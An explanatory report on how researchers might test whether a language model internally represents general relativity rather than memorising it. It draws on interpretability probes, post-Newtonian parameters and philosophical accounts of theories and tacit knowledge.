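# How to test whether a language model internally represents a scientific theory such as general relativity

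## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. General relativity is the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. A model can answer many questions about the theory because people have written a lot about it and the model was trained on much of that writing. Whether the model also represents the theory internally is a separate question, and researchers are still working out how to test it.

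Suppose someone asks a model how much the Sun bends starlight that just grazes its edge, and the model outputs 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The answer is correct; *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (Will, 2014) gives 1.7505. The question is what inside the model produced it.

A language model that outputs 1.75 arcseconds for the deflection of starlight grazing the Sun may have only memorized the number, which appears in textbooks and popular biographies of Einstein. If it had only learned to associate "starlight" and "Sun" with "1.75", it could not give the deflection for a ray passing ten times farther from the Sun's center unless that answer was also in its training text.

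The model may have stored a formula for the angle by which the Sun bends a ray of light, 4GM/(c²d), where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light and d the distance at which the ray passes the Sun's centre. With that formula, it could also calculate the angle for a ray passing ten times farther from the centre than one that grazes the Sun (about 0.175 arcseconds), or for a ray passing another star, but it could not calculate the orbit of Mercury.

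Or the model could have a structure from which it derives both the bending of light and other results. In general relativity, the curvature of space around the Sun accounts for half of the bending. Will explains that the same curvature also contributes to the extra delay of a radar signal passing close to the Sun and to the turning of Mercury's orbit by about 43 arcseconds a century. If a model derived all three results from a single representation of this curvature, changing that representation would shift all of them together. A model with three separate formulas would give the same answers, but changing one formula would leave the other two results unchanged.

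The answer "1.75 arcseconds" fits all of these possibilities. More questions of the same sort are of limited help, because textbooks also contain other standard results, such as Mercury's 43 arcseconds. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, an imaginary machine, now usually called Blockhead, that stores a reply to anything a questioner could ask. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat Blockhead as the null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. They think that language models in general are more than Blockheads, but even if they are right, a particular model could still have only memorized sentences about general relativity.

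### General relativity in brief

In Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, every mass pulls on every other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime instead of a force.

Einstein's route to general relativity started from the fact that bodies of any weight and material fall with the same acceleration. A person in free fall also feels weightless, as if floating far from any planet. From this Einstein developed the equivalence principle, which holds that in a small enough laboratory in free fall, physics works as it does where there is no gravity. The laboratory must be small because gravity differs a little from one spot to the next. In a large falling laboratory, two loose balls slowly drift together or apart, and in general relativity, this drift is a sign of curvature.

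In general relativity, spacetime, which is the three dimensions of space together with time, can curve. *The Meaning of Einstein's Equation* (Baez and Bunn, 2006) compares curved spacetime to the surface of a globe. Two people stand side by side on the equator and walk due north. Neither turns, yet they draw closer and collide at the pole. If they did not know the ground was curved, they might think a force had pulled them together. Each path is a geodesic, the nearest thing to a straight line on a curved surface. Light and bodies in free fall follow geodesics of spacetime.

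Einstein's field equations connect the curvature to its source:

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

On the left, G_μν is the Einstein tensor, which describes the curvature of spacetime at a point. On the right, T_μν is the energy-momentum tensor, which describes the matter and energy at that point, including pressure. G without indices is Newton's constant, and c is the speed of light. The indices μ and ν each run over the four dimensions of spacetime, so the equation represents sixteen equations, which symmetry reduces to ten (Pinochet 2024, *General relativity in a nutshell II*). Solving them means finding the metric, the set of quantities that determines distances and times between neighbouring events.

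Where gravity is weak and speeds are low, general relativity reduces to Newton's law to a very good approximation. The two theories differ in how much they predict gravity will bend light. Physicists who treated light as a stream of Newtonian particles calculated only half the correct bending, about 0.88 arcseconds for light grazing the Sun. Einstein did too in 1911, when he had the equivalence principle but not yet the curvature of space.

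### How a language model works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, it predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. The first predictions are no better than chance, but they become very good after billions of these steps, as Millière and Buckner describe.

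A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, and by the end they hold whatever the model has retained from its training text. They stay fixed while people use the model.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

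Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes a given input. They change with the prompt, so a question about starlight produces different activations from a question about Mercury, while the weights stay the same. If a model represents general relativity, one would therefore expect, roughly, that the weights encode the general laws and the activations encode the details of the case at hand, such as how strongly spacetime curves near a particular star.

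Fine-tuning is further training towards a narrower goal, done after the main training run. For chat models, developers often have people rank alternative replies, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a finding about the model before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

Describing a language model as a token predictor does not settle whether it represents a theory, so the question has to be investigated empirically. Some critics infer from the description that the model could not hold a theory, an inference that Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. To rule out a theory inside the network, a critic has to show that token prediction cannot give rise to one. The description is not evidence that a theory is present either. Representing the physics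 might help a model predict the next line of a physics textbook, but so might memorizing physics textbooks.

### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about whether a model "knows" general relativity often switch between four questions: whether it can state the theory, whether it can apply the theory to a problem, whether it represents the theory internally, and whether it could have discovered the theory. This report is about the third, and answering the others does not settle it.

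A model's ability to state the theory is the easiest evidence to check and the weakest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they then had to use a concept they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing new ones or editing them, failure rates were high for every model and every subject area. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and later ones may do better, but a fluent definition of spacetime curvature is still weak evidence that a model can do more than define it.

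Applying the theory is a harder test, and for most practical purposes it is the one that matters, but passing it does not show what is inside the model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe and the resulting board. The table would predict every position perfectly, but it would be odd to say that it contained a model of the game. Some researchers treat good enough performance as sufficient for a world model, meaning a recovered version of the states and rules behind the data. Li and colleagues instead define a world model by what happens inside the network, because people usually want to know whether success will carry over to cases unlike the ones tested.

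Nobody could write such a table for general relativity, because the number of possible problems is unlimited. The realistic alternative to representing the theory is a patchwork of separate formulas for topics such as light, orbits and clocks, with a rough sense of when to use each. A model with this patchwork can answer many exam questions correctly.

A model's failure to apply a theory is ambiguous too, because the model might have the right physical quantity in its activations and then get the arithmetic wrong. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 reads "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41". This quirk, which is unrelated to gravity, explains much of the trouble such models have with long numbers.

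Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2026 to give a system only what people knew before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. This would test discovery, which is important, but almost every physicist who knows the theory learned it from someone else. A model's failure to discover the theory would therefore be little evidence about whether it represents a theory it has read about. Success would be much stronger evidence, because the model could not have been reciting the theory. Even then, the model might have worked the theory out once, in pages of written reasoning, without the network itself coming to represent it.

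The remaining question is whether the model has an internal representation of the theory, meaning a state inside the model that carries information about something and that the model uses because it carries that information. Researchers have found small examples. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, describes a single vector, or list of numbers, that her group found. Adding it to the computation for a question about France retrieves "Paris", and adding it to the one for Poland retrieves "Warsaw". One component therefore serves many answers, rather than each capital being stored as an unconnected fact, and the researchers could isolate that component and observe its effect. A test for general relativity should look for this sort of evidence, though the theory would need many quantities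 standing in the right relations to one another, which is far more than "capital of" needs.

A model could also pass on this count and fail on the first. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that a system needs an internal representation of the world before it can produce a formal theory of it, but could have the representation and still be unable to write the theory down. Many people, for example, can catch a ball without being able to write down the physics of its motion.

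### Why the question is hard to test

The most obvious problem is that the training text contains the theory. Zhang argues that accuracy on physics benchmarks cannot, even in principle, distinguish understanding from earlier exposure to similar problems, and adding more problems does not fix that. One solution is to change the facts. Colour codes are common in the training data, so Pavlick's group reassigned them, telling a model, for instance, that "yellow" went with the code for green. When the researchers asked for other colours, the model gave codes shifted to match, which it could not have done by reciting the real ones. This method is harder to apply to a theory of gravity. Colours can all shift together and keep their relations, but changing one law of physics changes many consequences, and the researcher has to work out the new ones before grading any answers.

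The term "general relativity" is also ambiguous. It might mean the field equations, or the broader idea that falling bodies follow geodesics of a curved spacetime, but Will lists other theories that share that idea and can be told apart only by their numerical predictions. Even the field equations come in more than one form. Baez and Bunn express them in a single statement: a small ball of particles falling freely from rest begins to shrink at a rate proportional to its volume times the sum of the energy density and the pressures in the three directions of space. If this holds for balls with every possible starting velocity, it is equivalent to the ten equations. A researcher who searched a network for the components of the Einstein tensor and found none could wrongly conclude that the theory was absent, when the network used something closer to Baez and Bunn's statement.

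Philosophers also have several accounts of what "represents" means, and these differ on what counts as representation. Li and colleagues report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

The last difficulty is the most serious because it produces false successes. A network has many layers and a vast number of activations, so a researcher who may look anywhere, for anything, with any tool, will find something. Li and colleagues make this precise by comparing two routes from a state of the world, such as a star and a ray of light, to a simplified description of it, such as the curvature along the ray. In the first, a person works out the description directly from the world. In the second, the world gives rise to a text, the network turns the text into activations, and a readout function turns the activations into the description. The network contains a world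 model if the two routes agree. But if the readout can be any function, a researcher can define the description as whatever the readout produces, and the routes then agree by definition.

Suppose a prompt gives the mass M of a star and a distance r from its centre. Pinochet uses the ratio 2GM/(c²r) to gauge how strong relativistic effects are at that distance. A researcher trains a readout to recover this ratio from the model's activations, and it succeeds. If the readout is flexible enough, it could succeed even if the activations contain only the mass and distance copied from the prompt, because it can compute the ratio from them.

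Li and colleagues therefore require the researcher to restrict the readout in advance to a class of simple functions, usually linear ones, and to check that an equally simple function could not extract the same description directly from the input. Even a linear readout can mislead. If the activations hold the logarithms of mass and distance, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between them plus a constant, so a linear readout will compute it even if the network has never combined the two.

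## Stating what general relativity is for the purpose of a test

Restricting the readout in advance helps only if the researcher has also chosen a target variable, the quantity the readout should recover. Choosing it requires stating what general relativity consists of in enough detail that someone else could check whether a network represents it.

Linguists face the same problem with grammar. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) argues that nobody can tell whether a language model matches human linguistic abilities without a separate account of what those abilities are. In one popular kind of test the paper discusses, researchers give a model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and check whether it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A model can score well without encoding the rule being tested, because neural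 networks often exploit accidental statistical cues in test sets. To conclude that the model encodes the rule, a researcher needs a statement of it and some sentences on which the rule and the cue give different answers. A test for general relativity likewise needs a statement of the theory and some questions that distinguish it from such cues.

### What a theory is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) classifies philosophers' accounts of theories as syntactic, semantic or pragmatic. A tester would look for different things depending on which kind of account they used.

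On the syntactic view, which Rudolf Carnap, Hans Reichenbach and other logical empiricists developed in the early and mid twentieth century, a theory is a set of sentences. The encyclopedia article *Theories and Theoretical Terms* gives the logician's definition of a theory as the deductive closure of a set of axioms, meaning every proposition that follows from them. Reichenbach published an axiomatisation of relativity in 1924, and *Is Teleparallel Gravity really equivalent to General Relativity?* (Combi and Romero, 2017) lists axioms for general relativity in an appendix. Carnap and his colleagues also required sentences that tie the theory's terms to measurements. For example, an astronomer can't use a telescope to test "Light follows geodesics" until another sentence links a geodesic to the direction in which the astronomer sees a star.

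No network could store every consequence of Einstein's equations, so a tester who holds the syntactic view would look for a few principles and the ability to derive other statements from them. This fits a suggestion by the philosopher Hans Halvorson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a theory consists of sentences together with the inferential relations between them. One test would be to tell a model that lead falls faster than wood in some imaginary world. The claim that all falling bodies follow the geodesics of one spacetime would also be false there, because a lead ball and a wooden ball released together would take different paths. If the model's answers reflected the faster fall of lead but still included the geodesic claim, the model would have the sentences without the inferences.

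With this view, the tester can easily slip back into checking whether the model can state the theory, because a language model outputs sentences anyway. The choice of axioms is also partly arbitrary, since Baez and Bunn's statement is as good a starting point as the field equations.

Patrick Suppes, Bas van Fraassen and other defenders of the semantic view define a theory as a family of mathematical models, so that it doesn't depend on the wording used to state it. A model here is a mathematical structure in which the theory's laws hold, not a language model. General relativity's models include the curved spacetime around a single round star and an expanding universe. In van Fraassen's version, each variable of the theory is one dimension of an abstract space, each point in that space is a possible state of a system, and the laws determine which states can occur and which state follows which.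 The encyclopedia's example is a space capsule of known mass. Its position, velocity and acceleration take three numbers each, so its states form a nine-dimensional space, and Newton's laws determine which paths through that space are possible.

On this view, a tester looks for activations that vary with the theory's variables and computations that change those activations as the laws require. This is close to what Li and colleagues mean by a world model. A complete state in general relativity includes the metric at every point of space, which is far too much to look for at once, so the tester has to pick a small part of the theory, such as light and planets near one star.

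According to the pragmatic view, both of these accounts leave out most of what scientists know when they know a theory. Thomas Kuhn included in this knowledge exemplars, the solved problems from which students learn how to treat new ones. Nancy Cartwright stressed how much work it takes to apply a law to an actual case. To calculate the orbit of Mars, for example, a physicist might ignore every body except Mars and the Sun, a simplification that does not follow from Newton's laws. A tester who took this view would look for reusable skills, such as recognising that a problem is symmetric or that gravity is weak enough for an approximation.

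On the pragmatic view, a theory consists largely of solved problems and the skill of extending them. A philosopher who holds this view might count a good enough patchwork of formulas as general relativity, rather than as an alternative to it. Two researchers could then agree about everything inside a network and still disagree about whether it represents general relativity. Even Kuhn counted general laws among the ingredients, though, so he would not accept a set of formulas with nothing in common.

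According to the encyclopedia, the three views are hardly mutually exclusive, and a tester does not need to settle the philosophical dispute. The state-space version of the semantic view is the best starting point because it requires the tester to name variables and laws that an experiment can look for. The tester can then also require that a change to one principle carries through to its consequences, as in the syntactic view, and that the network picks suitable approximations in unfamiliar cases, as in the pragmatic view.

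### The same theory in different variables

Naming the variables also carries a risk, because physicists can write general relativity in variables that look nothing alike. On the globe, a person could carry an arrow from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way along the equator, and back to the pole. Even if they keep the arrow's direction as constant as the surface allows, it returns at a right angle to its original direction. Mathematicians define curvature by this kind of rotation around a closed path.

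A navigator might use another rule, under which an arrow keeps its direction if it keeps the same compass bearing. Around any loop that avoids the poles, the arrow returns with its original bearing, so this rule gives no curvature. It does give torsion, which means that small parallelograms fail to close. In the northern hemisphere, for example, a person who walks a kilometre east and then a kilometre north ends up at a slightly different spot from one who walks north first and then east. The globe and every distance on it are the same under both rules.

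Teleparallel gravity uses a rule like the navigator's for spacetime. In this version, spacetime is flat, and torsion accounts for the effects that general relativity usually attributes to curvature. *The Geometrical Trinity of Gravity* (2019) adds a third version, in which an arrow changes length but does not turn as one carries it, a property called non-metricity. According to *The teleparallel equivalent of general relativity* (2013), the field equations of the torsion version are exactly Einstein's. *The Non-Relativistic Geometric Trinity of Gravity* (2023) explains why the versions agree. The expressions from which physicists derive the equations differ between the three versions only by a boundary term, which does not change the equation of motion. *Trinity of Carrollian Gravity* (2026) starts from the observation that curvature is only one way to represent gravity in Einstein's theory.

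Failing to find spacetime curvature in a network does not show that the theory is absent, because the network might use something closer to torsion. Most writing about general relativity uses curvature, so there is no particular reason to expect a language model to use torsion, but a network does not necessarily compute with the variables used in its training text.

Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether the torsion version is the same theory. Weatherall and Meskhidze (2024), in *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?*, argue that it is not. They accept that the two make the same predictions, at least locally, but this is the weakest of several grades of equivalence. They think the theories should also match model for model, which these two do not. Only one torsion-free rule for carrying arrows respects a given metric, but many flat rules with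 torsion do. On the globe, for example, a navigator who chose a different pair of points as the "poles" would get another flat rule for the same surface. Many torsion descriptions therefore correspond to one spacetime in general relativity, and they conclude that teleparallel gravity contains surplus structure. Combi and Romero also deny the equivalence, but they count the extra structure as an advantage because it lets them define the energy and momentum of the gravitational field, which are problematic in general relativity.

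A tester can avoid most of this dispute by looking for the metric, which both versions contain. Weatherall and Meskhidze say that the many torsion descriptions of one spacetime have the metric in common, and that removing the surplus leaves general relativity. *Is there any Trinity of Gravity, to start with?* (2024), which argues against the idea of three equal versions, also treats the metric as fundamental to general relativity in any form. Looking for the metric is therefore safer than looking for curvature or torsion, but the numbers that make up a metric depend on the choice of coordinates, and physicists use several coordinate systems for the space around a single star. The tester should either try more than one system or choose a quantity that is the same in all of them, such as the time that a particular clock shows between two events.

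An experiment on much simpler physics suggests that the worry about variables arises in practice. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to predict motion. Each network learned one function of position and velocity for each physical system, such as a pendulum or a planet in orbit. A final layer, which all the systems shared, combined the derivatives of that function to predict the acceleration. This layer could draw on 172 terms, so it could express both standard reformulations of Newton's mechanics, the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian, as well as many expressions that no textbook contains.

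One network, trained only on a mass on a spring, predicted the motion accurately. The textbook law has a single term, which makes the acceleration proportional to the displacement and opposite in direction, but the network's version had 42 terms with significant weight. The function it learned resembled the spring's energy but took negative values, which the energy of this system does not. When Fu and colleagues added more systems, the networks became more alike. Their theories at first resembled the Hamiltonian description and later moved towards the Lagrangian, although the random starting weights also affected each network's final theory.

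These networks had differentiation built in and were not trained on text, so the result applies only loosely to language models. It does show that a network can predict well using variables that a physicist would not think to look for. It also suggests that a network that has to solve only one kind of problem could take many different internal forms, and that having to solve several kinds at once reduces the possibilities.

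### A worked example with two numbers

A good target for general relativity should therefore connect several kinds of problem. Will describes one such target, the parametrised post-Newtonian framework, which physicists already use to compare theories of gravity. It covers metric theories, in which falling bodies follow the geodesics of a metric and everything except gravity obeys special relativity in a small free-falling laboratory. Where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, nearly every metric theory gives a metric of the same form, and only the values of ten coefficients differ between theories.

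Two of the coefficients matter most here. The first, γ (gamma), measures how much curvature of space a unit of mass produces. The second, β (beta), measures how far the combined gravity of several masses departs from a simple sum. Around a single star at rest, the main terms of the metric are

g₀₀ = −1 + 2U − 2βU²

g_ij = (1 + 2γU) δ_ij

The first line is the time part of the metric, and the second is the space part. δ_ij equals 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. U stands for GM/(c²r), where M is the star's mass and r is the distance from its centre. At the edge of the Sun, U is about two millionths.

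From this metric, physicists derive how far the Sun bends a ray of light that grazes its edge, and how far Mercury's orbit turns in a century beyond what the pull of the other planets explains:

deflection = (1 + γ)/2 × 1.75 arcseconds

extra advance = (2 + 2γ − β)/3 × 42.98 arcseconds per century

In general relativity, γ and β both equal 1, so both fractions equal 1. If mass curved space only half as much, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the deflection would be 1.5/2 × 1.75, or about 1.31 arcseconds. The extra advance would be (2 + 1 − 1)/3 × 42.98, or about 28.7 arcseconds a century. Brans–Dicke gravity, a real rival theory that adds a second field alongside the metric, has exactly these values when its one adjustable constant is zero. Astronomers have ruled out this version because measurements of radio signals from the Cassini spacecraft showed that γ is within a few hundred-thousandths of 1.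 It is still useful for testing which theory a network uses, because a rival theory needs to make exact predictions but doesn't need to be true.

| Theory | γ | β | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Mercury's extra advance (arcseconds per century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 43.0 |
| Brans–Dicke gravity with its constant at zero | 0.5 | 1 | 1.31 | 28.7 |
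| A metric theory with neither effect | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 28.7 |
| Newtonian gravity, with light as particles | none | none | 0.88 | 0 |

No choice of γ and β reproduces Newton's theory, because every theory in the framework is a metric theory. Setting both to zero removes the curvature of space and the nonlinear term. This gives the Newtonian deflection of light but leaves Mercury with two thirds of the relativistic advance. The planet still follows a geodesic and obeys special relativity, and these alone make its orbit turn. Newton's theory has neither feature and predicts no extra advance. A researcher who used γ = β = 0 as the Newtonian rival would therefore mark a model wrong for giving the correct Newtonian answer.

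The table also shows why one prediction is never enough to identify a theory. The second and third rows give the same result for Mercury's orbit, and the third and fourth give the same result for light. Even general relativity's figure for Mercury, 42.98 arcseconds, is not unique to it. Setting γ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 gives the same figure, but those values would bend light by only 1.53 arcseconds.

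This tests a theory because the same number, γ, appears in both formulas, so if β stays at 1, the two results have to change together. If the Sun bent light by a fraction x of Einstein's value, Mercury's extra advance would have to be (4x − 1)/3 of Einstein's value. If light bent 90% as much, the advance would drop to about 37.2 arcseconds. The extra delay of a radar signal passing near the Sun depends on γ through the same factor as the deflection, so it would also fall to 90%. Someone who had only memorised 1.75 and 43 could change the first to 1.58 but would have no reason to change the second.

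The two numbers γ and β do not capture the whole theory. Einstein-Æther gravity, which adds a field that picks out a preferred state of motion, also has γ = β = 1. It differs from general relativity in other coefficients, which describe whether the results of gravity experiments depend on the laboratory's speed through the universe. The formulas also fail for black holes, where gravity is strong. Passing every test involving γ and β would therefore show only that a network represents the weak-field part of general relativity, or of a very similar theory. Showing that it represents the general idea that gravity is geometry would establish even less, because physicists can also write Gunnar Nordström's 1913 theory entirely in terms of a metric, and that theory predicts that light does not bend.

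### The formulas are also in textbooks

Will's formulas are published, so a language model may have memorised them. A model that had stored (1 + γ)/2 and (2 + 2γ − β)/3 as two unrelated strings of symbols could still answer correctly for every value of γ.

The objection is right about behaviour, and it also applies to tests that look inside the network. If the prompt says that γ is 0.5, the network might copy that number into its activations and feed it into two separately memorised formulas. If a researcher then changed the copied number, both answers would shift together, just as they would if the network derived both from one representation of curved space.

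Leaving γ out of the prompt helps a little. The researcher can say that the Sun bends starlight by 1.31 arcseconds and ask for Mercury's advance. The model must then get γ from the formula for bending before it can use the formula for the advance. But this is still only school algebra, and a model that had memorised both formulas could do it.

A better test changes the metric in a way that the published formulas do not cover. Suppose that the space part of the metric departed from flatness in proportion to 1/r² instead of 1/r, and that the Sun still bent a grazing ray by 1.75 arcseconds, half from the time part and half from the space part. For a ray passing twice as far from the Sun's centre, the time part's contribution would halve to 0.44 arcseconds and the space part's would fall to a quarter, or 0.22, for a total of 0.66. The standard formula, with γ chosen to match the grazing ray,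 gives 0.88. A model that answers 0.88 has probably applied the memorised formula, while one that answers 0.66 has probably worked from the metric. The answer alone would not show what the network represents internally, but it would help distinguish these two explanations, which the textbook questions cannot do.

### A checklist for a usable target

Before running any experiment, a tester should be able to write down five things. The entries for the example above would look like this:

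1. **Variables.** The target is γ, the amount of curvature of space per unit of mass, in the coordinates that Will uses. A description in terms of torsion counts if it gives the same metric. The prompt should not state γ or let a simple readout calculate it from the other numbers. If the prompt gives only the deflection at the Sun's edge, γ is a linear function of that deflection, so the researcher should vary the star's mass and the distance of the ray too, and still run the check on the input that Li and colleagues require.
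2. **Laws.** The formulas for deflection, orbital advance and radar delay specify what must change when γ changes. The tester should also list what must stay the same. The length of Mercury's year, for example, should hardly move.
3. **Domain.** The formulas hold for weak gravity and slow-moving bodies, as in the solar system. A positive result supports no claim about black holes or the early universe.
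4. **Rivals.** Some are other theories of gravity, such as Newton's and Brans–Dicke. Others are rival hypotheses about the network, meaning other accounts of the same correct answers: it may have recited a passage, or it may have used separate formulas.
5. **Cases where the rivals disagree.** For each pair of rivals, there should be at least one question to which they give different answers, with both answers calculated in advance. If two rivals agree on every question in the test, the tester has to add a question or drop the claim to have told them apart.

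## Deciding what counts as representing a theory internally

A tester who has filled in this checklist knows what to look for but still has to decide what would count as finding it in a network. Philosophers and linguists have argued over a similar problem since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky claimed that everyone who speaks a language knows its grammar. Most people cannot state the rules of English grammar, so this knowledge would have to be tacit.

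Rules of grammar may describe what speakers do without speakers knowing those rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist, who can round a corner without knowing the complicated equations that describe how.

The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed this problem in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), distinguishing between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if it conforms to the rule, for whatever reason. A rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and could state it. Chomsky's followers believed in an intermediate case, in which speakers have the rules in mind only implicitly. On their view, two sets of rules might allow exactly the same sentences, yet only one would be correct, because speakers would have only that one in mind. It is not obvious what evidence could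 show which set speakers have in mind.

A language model's correct answers about gravity fit general relativity in the way that a cyclist's movements fit the equations for balancing a bicycle. If the model first writes out the formula for the bending of light and then follows it, this is closer to what Quine called guidance, but it only shows that the model can state and apply the formula. Representing the theory internally is the case in between, in which the network uses the theory to produce its answers without stating it.

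### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to choose between two such sets of rules, using an imaginary language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. For example, one name refers to John, and one predicate means "is bald". *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out the example and criticises it.

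The language can be described with 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence, or with only 21. Of the 21, ten give the person each name refers to, ten give the meaning of each predicate, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the person named. The two descriptions assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker's use of the language fits both.

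Evans's solution was to ask what causes the speaker to understand each sentence. The list describes a speaker with 100 separate internal states, one for each sentence. The shorter description corresponds to a speaker with 20 states, one for each name and predicate. Two of these states together produce the speaker's understanding of a sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences.

How the speaker learns the language is evidence about these states. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, which makes 19 because "John is bald" is in both groups. A speaker with 20 states should then understand the other 81 sentences without having heard them, while a speaker with 100 states should understand none of them.

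Loss of understanding is also evidence. If an injury makes someone forget what "John is bald" means, and they forget what the other nine sentences about John mean at the same time, their understanding of all ten probably depended on a single state.

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account in 1987, showed that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate, describes his example of a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two types of nutrient. When the supply fails, the speaker loses sentences in the same groups as someone who had forgotten a name or a predicate. The losses look as if they come from the shorter description, but the failed nutrient supply causes them.

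Davies therefore added revision as a test. Suppose the speaker learns that the name in "John is bald" actually refers to John's brother. If the speaker reinterprets the other nine sentences containing that name without further teaching, all ten depended on one piece of information. In the grid of memory cells, correcting one cell would leave the others unchanged.

Revision can also distinguish between descriptions that are much more alike. The blog post mentions a third description, with only 20 axioms, in which the axiom for each predicate already includes how to combine it with a name. If the speakers agreed to reverse the meaning of every sentence, so that "John is bald" meant that he is not, a speaker with a separate rule for combining words could understand all 100 sentences after making one change, while a speaker with the rule built into each predicate would have to make ten changes.

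Davies's general requirement is that the causal structure inside the speaker match the logical structure of the theory. Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) calls this the mirror constraint. Heal's *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994) explains that each proposition of the theory needs its own element inside the person, and that these elements must combine causally in the way the propositions combine logically.

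Wright objected that if the evidence shows only that one state helps cause the speaker's understanding of all the sentences about John, a researcher could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that causal fact. The researcher would not have to give the state a meaning, such as "this name refers to John". Wright also noticed that Evans's speaker has 20 states while the description has 21 axioms. No state corresponds to the rule for combining a name with a predicate, although the description would be useless without that rule.

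### The same test for gravity

In the γ example, the predictions about light, radar and Mercury correspond to the sentences, and a single state that carries the value of γ corresponds to the state for a name.

If switching off one component of a network spoils its answers about the bending of light, the delay of radar signals and Mercury's orbit, that is only weak evidence that the answers rely on a shared theory. The network might use that component whenever it writes a number with a decimal point, which has nothing to do with gravity. Changing the value that an internal state carries gives much better evidence, because the tester can calculate how far each answer should move.

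Revision could also have a nutrient-style example, a possibility the blog post raises. Suppose a network has a state that scales all of its relativistic corrections up or down. If a tester reduced that state by a quarter, the deflection of light would fall from 1.75 to 1.31 arcseconds, just as it would if γ fell to 0.5. But Mercury's extra advance would also fall by a quarter, to 32.2 arcseconds a century, whereas the theory with γ = 0.5 gives 28.7. Only a result of 28.7 would support the claim that the state carries γ. The length of Mercury's year should hardly change in either case, so a large change in it would suggest that the tester had disrupted the calculation.

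This partly answers Wright's first objection too. General relativity predicts how much each answer will change, while a bare statement that one state lies behind three answers does not. Wright's missing state also suggests looking for the laws in the weights. The rule that relates γ to the star's mass and the light's path may lie there and not be a state at all. In an alternative to Evans's account, Wright says that the axioms need not correspond one-to-one to physical states. A tester who searched the activations for an item corresponding to each law could therefore miss a network that follows all of them.

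Heal raises another problem for the mirror constraint, using the example of someone who carries a spare heart and experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will react. The spare heart's size and muscle strength each affect a group of predictions, so changing either would change all the predictions in its group. By Davies's standard, this person has a tacit theory of hearts, even though they only have a heart to experiment on.

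The counterpart in a network would be a small simulator that traces a ray of light past a star step by step. On the semantic view from the previous section, a theory is a family of structures in which the laws hold. A simulator that follows those laws for any star and any value of γ is about as close to such a family as a network could get. A tester who takes that view should therefore count it as a success, though some philosophers might deny that a simulator is a theory.

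Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. His example was a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from their family or feed it to an enemy, depending on what they want, while the rat can only avoid it. Tacit knowledge of grammar is like the rat's state because it is used only to produce and understand sentences, and the blog post concludes that such a state is not knowledge. Finding a state for γ would not show that a model believes general relativity either, but a state that served many purposes would support a stronger claim than one that only helped with textbook problems.

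### What makes a state a representation

Researchers who study language models need a definition that they can check in a network. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses one that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*. Harding has three criteria:

- **Information.** The pattern of activations carries information about a property.
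- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a particular input to get the property wrong.

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman gives the formula

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose that half the problems in a test have γ = 1 and half have γ = 0.5. The uncertainty about γ is then one bit. If a state in the network indicates the right value nine times out of ten, with errors equally likely in both directions, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries 0.53 bits of information about γ.

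Carrying information is a weak requirement, because γ carries exactly as much information about the state as the state carries about γ. Information is also everywhere. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it represents the streets, not the ink, because people use it to find their way around them.

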